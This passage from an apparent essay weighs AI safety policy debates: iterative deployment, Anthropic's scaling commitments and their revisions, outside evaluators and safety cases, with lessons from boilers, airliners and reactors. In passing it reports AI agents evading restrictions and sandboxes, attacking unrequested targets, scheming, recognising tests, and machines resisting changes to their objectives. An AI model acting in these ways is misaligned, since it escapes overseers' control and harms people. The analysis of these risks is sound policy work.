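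LeCun claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell then replied with the example of climate change. Nobody had designed fossil-fuel companies to threaten humanity, he said, yet they had pursued a fixed objective, profit, and outwitted everyone else. LeCun also objected that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous, because developers trained a system in advance and it could not spontaneously depart from what it had learned when carrying out its task. That objection is weaker now, since agents work alone for hours and find their own ways round obstacles.

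By the end, LeCun thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when bad effects emerge. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

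The Facebook case partly supports LeCun. The objective was wrong, people noticed, and the company changed it. But the software could not resist the change, whereas the robot in Russell's model has a reason to resist and a button that lets it do so. Bengio's last point was that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. LeCun's own list therefore commits him to settling one part of the safety design early. Developers must be able to change a machine's objective, and know that it won't stop them, before it becomes strong enough to resist correction.

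### Iterative deployment at OpenAI

OpenAI has made learning by building into a policy. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, the company said it had come to expect a continuous series of increasingly useful AI systems, so that developers could learn from each one how to make the next one safe. Releasing models would also give society time to adapt. If AI were instead to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, developers could only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI said it had taken this approach in 2019, when it initially held back a language model called GPT-2.

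Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that it was already practising iterative deployment when it released GPT-2 gradually, The Decoder reports. His more serious charge, according to Fortune (2025), was that the new statement biased the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Iterative deployment does not determine who has the burden of proof, because a company can believe that it learns from releases and still require itself to show that each one is safe enough.

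OpenAI also named "embracing uncertainty" as a principle. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, people should wait until they know how to avoid that. OpenAI draws the opposite conclusion from uncertainty, that developers should keep building and learn from each system. This is reasonable if the next system will be only a little more dangerous than the last. Even then the lessons may not carry over, and OpenAI itself called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

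The best evidence for the policy comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, a model designed to work alone for long periods got around restrictions where earlier models had given up, and the company's tests had not captured this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. A safety design written before the model existed would probably have missed some of these failures too.

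The case gives less support to LeCun's view. According to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, LeCun blamed recent incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes. Engineers can fix leaky sandboxes, but OpenAI's earlier models had not found the gaps, so the model's persistence was part of the cause, and a sandbox that was adequate for one model may fail with the next.

OpenAI's policy has since moved closer to those of its critics. In April 2026 its chief executive wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that iterative deployment was one of the most important things the company had figured out, but he also expected periods when developers would have to solve serious problems before going further. By September, OpenAI was writing safety cases before some of the training runs it expected to make models much more capable, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals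 'two ways AI progress could go very badly'*. Altman said earlier safety frameworks had dealt mainly with finished models.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wanted developers to show that their safeguards work before a model reaches each capability threshold. OpenAI now accepts that some of the evidence must come before training, but it still expects to get much of that evidence from the previous model. Robinson attacked this part of the policy when he resigned.

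### Resilience, and safety before release

Altman described resilience, the ability to cope with harm when it comes, as one form of iterative deployment. A model might help someone create a new pathogen, and no AI company can protect the public from that by itself, so society needs countermeasures that work against any pathogen. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and put resilience ahead of attempts to assure a model's safety in advance.

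Their reasoning starts from misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether a marketer or a fraudster sends it, so no change to the model will reliably stop fraud. The main defences have to be elsewhere, such as in the filters that scan incoming email. Narayanan and Kapoor also think policymakers have no trustworthy estimates of the odds of an AI catastrophe, so they favour measures that would help in many possible futures, such as better incident reporting and stronger cyber defences.

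Narayanan and Kapoor are not much worried by machines that take an objective too literally. They argue that a system with so little common sense would fail at unimportant tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. This is a good answer to the clumsy coffee robot, but a weaker one to a system that behaves well in small matters because it can tell that people are testing it. Resilience also has a limit, because a society cannot recover from an irreversible failure as it can from a wave of fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that kind of loss of control as speculative, and much of their case rests on their expectation that AI will spread slowly enough for people to adapt.

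Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology and wants more progress, accepts that engineers used to learn from disasters. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (The Roots of Progress, 2023), he recalls that the first cars had no seat belts or turn signals, and that many early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation damage. He writes that finding and fixing the causes of such harm reliably improved safety, but "people had to die before safety measures were put in place". During the 20th century, people came to expect more care before a product reached the public. Crawford counts this change as part of progress and wants AI developers to identify risks early and work on solutions.

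He also thinks that concern for safety can go too far, and he blames it for stunting nuclear power and delaying medical treatments that would have saved lives. For AI he would prefer something like the American approach to self-driving cars, in which companies develop the technology and introduce it cautiously and gradually. His examples concern what happens before release. A drug company has to make a drug before it can run a trial, and the trial protects the public because the drug stays under control during it. To rely on the same arrangement, a developer of powerful AI has to be able to keep the model under control while testing it.

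## The case for building in steps that depend on safety evidence

Drug trials also run in phases. A company first gives a new drug to a few people, and may not give it to thousands until the results justify it. Under the middle position in the dispute, AI developers would work in much the same way. A developer would design safety for just the next model, and would build or release that model only when it had evidence that the design works. It wouldn't have to know how to make a superintelligence safe before training a far less capable model.

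Companies usually tie development to safety evidence through conditional commitments, which require them to stop when a model reaches a stated capability unless the promised safeguards are ready. Under iterative deployment, by contrast, a company can carry on until it sees a problem. Conditional commitments work only if dangerous abilities appear gradually enough for a test to give warning, and if the company actually stops when the test comes out badly. Anthropic's commitments, the best known, have run into difficulty with both conditions.

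### From a test to a decision

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with advice from ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The policy deals with catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are modeled on biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. A chess program would be at ASL-1, and Anthropic put its own 2023 chatbot at ASL-2. A model reaches ASL-3 if it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own.

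Anthropic set a numerical threshold for self-copying. A model would count as ASL-3 if it succeeded on 50% of a set of tasks, or if it could reach that rate with extra training that cost less than 1% of the original training.

The tests had to give early warning. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It tested after every fourfold increase and wanted a sixfold margin between the warning sign and the danger. Suppose a model with 1 unit of effective compute falls just short of the warning sign. With a sixfold margin, the danger begins at 6 units or later, and the next test comes at 4, so Anthropic would find out in time. If the margin were really only threefold, the danger would begin at 3 units, before the next test.

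Once the warning sign appeared, Anthropic could train the model further only if ASL-3 security was in place. That security had to make criminals unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights and make theft a significant expense even for a state. Release had separate conditions, including automatic detection of misuse and intensive attacks by expert testers, so Anthropic could be allowed to continue training a model before it was allowed to release it.

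The sixfold margin turned out to be the weak part. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy updates page that, after a year, its tests in one field had not been designed to establish that margin, and its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It removed the figure from the next version of the policy.

The commitment did have an effect, though. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. In announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop these safeguards. This is the best evidence that conditional commitments can work, because the company wrote down a demanding requirement in advance and later met it at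 a cost it considered reasonable.

### The promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for the relevant level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

Anthropic wrote detailed rules only for the next level. It promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, and to do the same for each level after that. The company called this "building the airplane while flying it". It had a fair reason for working this way, since the higher AI levels describe systems that nobody has built, unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover microbes that already exist.

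Anthropic's promise to pause, which it withdrew in 2026, bound the company to follow certain procedures and to stop if it could not. It did not guarantee safety, though some press accounts described it that way when it was withdrawn. By 2025, the stated aim of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was to keep risks "below acceptable levels", which leaves room for residual risk. The closest Anthropic came to a guarantee was a 2023 commitment not to release an ASL-3 model until thorough testing found no risk of catastrophe, but testing can miss a risk. Anthropic also admitted in the 2023 policy that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was generally not yet possible.

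The press accounts were right that Anthropic had given up something important. The old promise did not depend on what other companies did.

The list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company had been loosening the policy for some time. In October 2024 it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, and it decided that the self-copying abilities in its original test should lead to more testing rather than ASL-3 safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. It argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get access to an unguarded model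 through a jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft.

Some of these reasons are good. But a company that can rewrite its promise can do so just before the promise becomes hard to keep, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the change is an improvement or an excuse.

### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic thinks the developer of such a model should make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe with it, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself promises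 security research, thorough logging of its AI development, tests of the model's behaviour and regular reports. It says it cannot guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

Two new documents partly replace the old promise. A "Frontier Safety Roadmap" sets out goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments, though it will publicly grade its progress on them. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, assessing the dangers its models pose and its safeguards against them, and explaining whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

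Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
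| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row is an inference, since the policy has no entry for that situation. Anthropic most fears having to choose in that situation. The company argued that if one developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

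In its announcement Anthropic added three more practical reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it was hard to persuade others to act. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And one company alone might be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection. A report from the research institute RAND had found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to pass, but it thought that would go against the purpose of the policy.

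One reply appears in a footnote to Anthropic's 2023 policy. The footnote ruled out relaxing safeguards because of other companies' language models, since a catastrophic risk from those models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to pose one too. The new policy does not fully reverse this, because Anthropic still commits to reporting when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. But it can now go ahead despite those risks, even if its case relies heavily on what competitors are doing, provided that its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, approve.

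Another reply is that a promise to pause is only useful when pausing would hurt the company that made it. A company that is far ahead, or whose competitors are all careful, loses little by pausing. Anthropic's argument about competitors may still be correct, but if it is, voluntary conditional commitments fail when people most need them. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but any company has that freedom without a policy.

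OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the company releases a model that reaches a "Critical Capability Level". Anthropic moved closer to both companies when it dropped its unilateral promise, since they had already reserved the option to respond to less careful competitors.

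### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

In September 2026, seven months after Anthropic gave up the promise to pause, its head called for the whole industry to slow down. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies take longer to improve their models so that safety work can keep up, but he did not propose halting training.

Amodei thinks the pause that an open letter called for in 2023 made little sense then, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do enough, and go wrong in enough ways, to teach researchers a great deal. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach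 critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a good argument about one kind of research. Even without stronger models, companies could have used extra time in 2023 to better protect their model weights, and governments could have used it to train inspectors. Amodei counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now, and it would have been a benefit in 2023 too.

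Two developments changed his mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of unchecked progress, which will require government support. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side's compliance can be verified.

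Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned to legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describe his five principles in detail:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
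- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- **Pacing.** The authorities could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

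A power to block models on those last grounds would legally bind every developer to the promise that Anthropic gave up in February. It is also Amodei's answer to careless competitors at home, since a company that stopped would no longer lose its place to a rival that didn't. For competitors abroad, he wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, which he thinks would give American companies room to be careful. President Trump has instead used competition with China to argue for lighter rules.

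Anthropic has started to apply some of the principles to itself. InfoCom reports that the company plans to try a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. It has also put off pre-training its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve alignment. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay. The delay is some evidence that a company will slow down without a binding promise, although six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an indefinite halt.

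Some critics think conditional steps are too weak. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, Common Dreams reports. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no reason for his belief that powerful AI can be built safely, or for thinking he would notice if he were wrong. A conditional commitment is meant to provide that assurance by setting in advance what would count as a reason to stop.

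### Who checks the evidence

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether development can continue. Both work for the company that wants to sell the model. An air tank manufacturer also has an interest in passing its own tank, but it follows rules that someone else wrote.

In an outside review, METR (2026) found that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR thought the results were of little use for judging the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording and coarseness of the questions, and its own earlier finding that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that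 AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

The fact that METR could publish this counts in the system's favour. METR has since reviewed parts of Anthropic's August report. Its staff have also spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI, joined by a researcher from another organisation for the OpenAI work, and found new weaknesses in both.

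Embedded evaluators are meant to go further. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each committed at least $1 billion over five years to this kind of work. By mid-October, six METR employees had desks and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these. The evaluators cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

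Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval before it publishes. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. The companies also choose who reviews them, according to CNA.

Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a company like Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Krell points out that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them. He would still rather have the six evaluators than none. A more serious limit is that the evaluators cannot stop a training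 run. More of them would learn more, but their findings would still matter only if the company, the public or a government acted on them.

The American government has so far left that to the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an outside auditor, and has an independent board committee oversee the other three layers. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The accord makes it more likely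 that somebody outside the company will see the evidence, but it doesn't specify what evidence should make a company stop.

### Vague thresholds and weak arguments

A conditional commitment needs a threshold that people can recognise when a model crosses it. Anthropic struggled to tell whether its models had crossed one for biological weapons risk. The models came to pass most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

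The same thing happened with AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. After version 3.0 came out, readers also noted that its reference to doubling the pace of AI progress could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the speed at which models improve. Anthropic explained in April that it meant the latter.

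Holden Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends vague commitments as first attempts. Karnofsky argues that mature research on AI risk could easily take decades, so companies should try out their commitments, notice what goes wrong and improve them, as they do with early versions of a product. He suggests that critics should worry less about rigour and more about how often a company revises its framework and whether it eventually resolves the questions it has left open.

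This applies iterative deployment to the safety rules themselves, and it has the same weakness, since it works only as long as the early versions fail harmlessly. Karnofsky's test also gives an awkward result for Anthropic, which has revised its policy often and openly, but whose most important revision removed the requirement to stop.

A developer can deal with an unclear result by acting as if the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 safeguards. This is sensible when the safeguards are affordable. A developer is much less likely to keep doing it if the next set of safeguards would make the company lose its place in the market, or if nobody knows how to build them.

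Anthropic now puts more weight on safety arguments, partly because fixed lists of controls proved too rigid. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong case that the risk is low, without prescribing how. This approach depends heavily on people writing and judging these cases well.

Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision the company has already made. They also found cruder faults in AI safety cases. One, for example, gave evidence that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument for why the evidence supported that claim. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases are bad for developers' judgement and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. People whose job is to argue that a model is safe do have a reason to stop looking for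 problems once the argument seems good enough.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence of risk. They sketch how one might work for dangerous knowledge about weapons. Developers can't remove all of this knowledge from the enormous training data, so they train the model to refuse dangerous requests. That method is imperfect, so they add another safeguard and record its effect. Someone with the authority to do so then has to accept the remaining risk or pay for more protection. In one experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A safety case would have to record who accepts the remaining risk and why.

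This would make the reasoning easier to check, but it would not supply missing evidence or make up for tests that a model can recognise as tests. AI also lacks industry standards like those car makers use to derive their detailed safety requirements.

Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as pre-training, because a decision at one stage affects the risks at another. This is a problem for building in steps, since each step needs its own decision. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping one safety case for the system's whole life and revising it before each step. The developer would then have to use evidence from one model to support the decision to build the next, and explain why that evidence still applied.

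## What the history of aircraft, reactors and steam engines shows

People on every side of the dispute cite older industries, and they often draw opposite conclusions from the same ones. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun's view that worrying now about the alignment of superhuman AI is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, and that AI will become safe as cars and aeroplanes did, by "iterative refinement". Imbue, a company that works on AI agents, attributes the safety of planes and reactors to engineers who designed it in from the start and understood every component, which AI researchers cannot yet do. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that Robinson admires nuclear plants and busy airports for their "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

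In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thought AI at its present stage was best compared with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wanted regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with qualified outsiders testing large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He added that the most powerful systems might soon be less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear materials that could be made into a weapon, and that these might need stricter rules.

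The histories give each of these people some support, though less than a one-line comparison suggests.

### Steam boilers

James Watt's steam engines of the late 18th century ran at little more than atmospheric pressure. Higher pressure would have given more power from a smaller engine, but Watt refused to use it because he thought the boilers might burst. After his patent ran out in 1800, Richard Trevithick in Britain and Oliver Evans in the United States built high-pressure engines. In 1803 one of Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed four men. Watt and his business partner wanted Parliament to ban high pressure, and Trevithick later recalled Watt saying that Trevithick deserved to be hanged. Watt was right about the danger, but he also had a commercial interest in a ban because he sold the competing engine.

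After the Greenwich explosion, Trevithick tried to make his boilers safer by adding a second safety valve that the operator could not adjust, and a lead plug that would melt and release the steam if the water ran low. But he had no theory of the boiler. *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (Leveson, 1994) describes how engineers soon learned a great deal about steam in the cylinder but very little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion affected it. Many safety devices failed because their designers did not understand what they were guarding against.

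By the usual estimate, 233 explosions on American steamboats killed about 2,560 people between 1816 and 1848. The lessons came from accidents that harmed passengers and crew, most of whom had no idea that they were taking part in an experiment. In the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers exploded. Its researchers burst some on purpose and disproved a popular theory that overheated boilers turned water into explosive hydrogen. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, which required inspectors to test boilers with water under pressure. Explosions continued even after the stronger law, and in 1865 the boilers of the steamboat Sultana blew up on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people.

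People made boilers safe by building and repairing them, which took more than half a century. But the Franklin Institute's experiments needed only boilers, furnaces and a safe distance, so people could have done many of them before steamboats carried large numbers of passengers. The deaths seem to have contributed more to funding and political will than to knowledge about boilers.

Leveson, a specialist in software safety, thought that computers controlling dangerous machinery had caused few accidents by 1994 because engineers had been slow to rely on them. She was concerned because their use was growing fast.

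### The Comet and the 737 MAX

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. De Havilland knew that repeatedly pressurising the cabin might weaken the metal, so it put a section of fuselage through about 18,000 simulated flights, many more than it expected any Comet to make. The company had little in common with the engineers LeCun imagines in 1960, who put a thousand people on an untested jet.

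In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. Another fell into the sea off Elba in January 1954, killing 35. The airline grounded its Comets and made dozens of changes to address every cause its engineers could think of. It resumed flights on 23 March without knowing the actual cause. On 8 April a third Comet broke up near Naples with 21 people on board.

Investigators then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurised the cabin. It split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, many of them real flights made before the test. De Havilland's earlier result was wrong by a factor of about six because the company had already used the same section of fuselage for a strength test at up to twice the normal pressure. That test had slightly stretched the metal at the corners of the openings, which made it resist fatigue better than the metal of a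 new aircraft.

Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* (2001) attributes the Comet break-ups partly to the aircraft's square windows, and notes that Britain lost its lead in commercial jets. Investigators traced the failure in the Elba wreckage to an opening for a radio aerial in the cabin roof, where stress concentrated at the corners as it would at those of a square window. The break-ups killed passengers and crew, and de Havilland lost its market. Other manufacturers mainly benefited, because they could read the findings of a public inquiry.

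The Comet's history therefore supports both sides. Careful analysis beforehand missed the fault, as supporters of iterative deployment would expect, and engineers found it by studying a failure. But the deaths near Naples happened because the Comet returned to service before anyone understood the previous crash.

Aviation had more than 60 years of further experience when Boeing introduced the 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner from the 1960s. The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover. The two crashes killed 346 people.

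Engineers had known for decades before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes that a critical system should not depend on one sensor. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

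*Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, attributes the Boeing crashes to flaws that the company's management knew about and downplayed. Yudkowsky and Soares use the case to argue that carelessness does not automatically put a company out of business. Boeing is still one of the two largest makers of airliners, so market pressure was not a substitute for regulation.

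### The first reactor and Chernobyl

The first nuclear reactor is the best example of designing safety before the machine was built. Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started it on 2 December 1942 beneath the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. It was a pile of graphite blocks and uranium in which each splitting atom released neutrons that could split others. The danger was that the reaction would grow too fast for anyone to stop it.

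Fermi had good reason to think the reaction would not run out of control. Physicists had already found that some of the neutrons, less than 1%, emerge seconds or even minutes late. A reactor that only just sustains its reaction depends on these late neutrons, so its power rises slowly enough for people to respond. The team had also built about 30 smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction, and it measured the neutrons as the full pile grew, so it could predict which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining.

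The means of stopping the reaction were in place before it started. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, could slide into the pile. One would drop in automatically if the reaction passed a set level. Another hung from a rope, and a physicist stood by with an axe to cut it. Three men stood above with a cadmium solution to pour over the pile if the rods failed. Fermi ran the reactor at about half a watt and then shut it down.

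Nobody was hurt, but Arthur Compton, who ran the project, had approved a nuclear experiment in the middle of a large city without asking the university's president or the people who lived nearby.

The 30 smaller piles complicate the lesson because Fermi's team did learn by building them. But those piles could not run away, and the team had a theory that connected their behaviour to that of the full reactor. Supporters of iterative deployment hope to learn from weaker AI models in the same way, but they have no equivalent theory.

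Even good theory missed some problems. In September 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, lost power within hours of its first proper start-up. The reaction was producing a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons, and nobody had allowed for it. The project survived because engineers from the chemical company DuPont had insisted on room for about a third more fuel than the physicists' plan required, and the extra fuel overcame the xenon. The engineers had left this margin for problems they could not predict, which may be the most a safety design can do about such problems.

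Physicists can do the calculations before a test and still leave something out. Compton relied on a calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and that calculation was correct. But bomb designers working in the same tradition later made a serious error about the size of an explosion. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the American test of a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert. Fallout reached people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

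Soviet engineers designed the Chernobyl reactor with shutdown rods, but the rods helped cause the explosion on 26 April 1986. The operators were testing whether the turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor was running at low power and was unstable, with nearly all the rods withdrawn. When the operators pressed the emergency button, the rods began to move in from the top. Their graphite tips initially increased the reaction in the lower part of the core, and the power surged.

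Engineers had seen this effect in 1983, during tests at a reactor of the same type in Lithuania. The designers told other plants about it, but nobody changed the rods at Chernobyl and the operators did not understand the danger. Two workers died on the night of the explosion, and radiation killed 28 more workers and firefighters within months. The authorities eventually moved more than 300,000 people from their homes. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from the radiation, though other estimates are much higher. Soviet engineers modified the rods in the remaining reactors of this type only after the disaster.

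Robinson's praise for nuclear plants therefore applies only to some plants. Chernobyl had a safeguard on paper for the emergency that destroyed it, but it lacked an organisation that would stop when a test gave a strange result.

### Why airliners became so reliable

John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, thinks people misunderstand how aviation achieved its safety record. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he considers a system that must fail no more than once in 10,000 hours. To design it, engineers need to know about everything likely to happen to it in that time, including odd weather, unexpected corrosion and rare combinations of inputs. If the target is one failure in 100,000 hours, they also need to know about events ten times rarer. Each stricter target makes it more likely that their theories and tests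 have missed something important.

The accident record of modern airliners implies that their critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. No test programme could establish that, because ten aircraft flying day and night would need more than 11,000 years to reach a billion hours. A fleet of 20,000 airliners, each flying ten hours a day, would reach it in about 14 years.

Downer argues that the industry learned from that kind of experience. Engineers calculated and measured what they could, then used crashes and near misses to find what they had overlooked. The process took decades and depended on expensive practices. Companies had to investigate their failures thoroughly and accept blame. They also had to keep to one basic design and delay or give up attractive new materials and technologies, because lessons from an old aircraft are useful only if the new one is similar.

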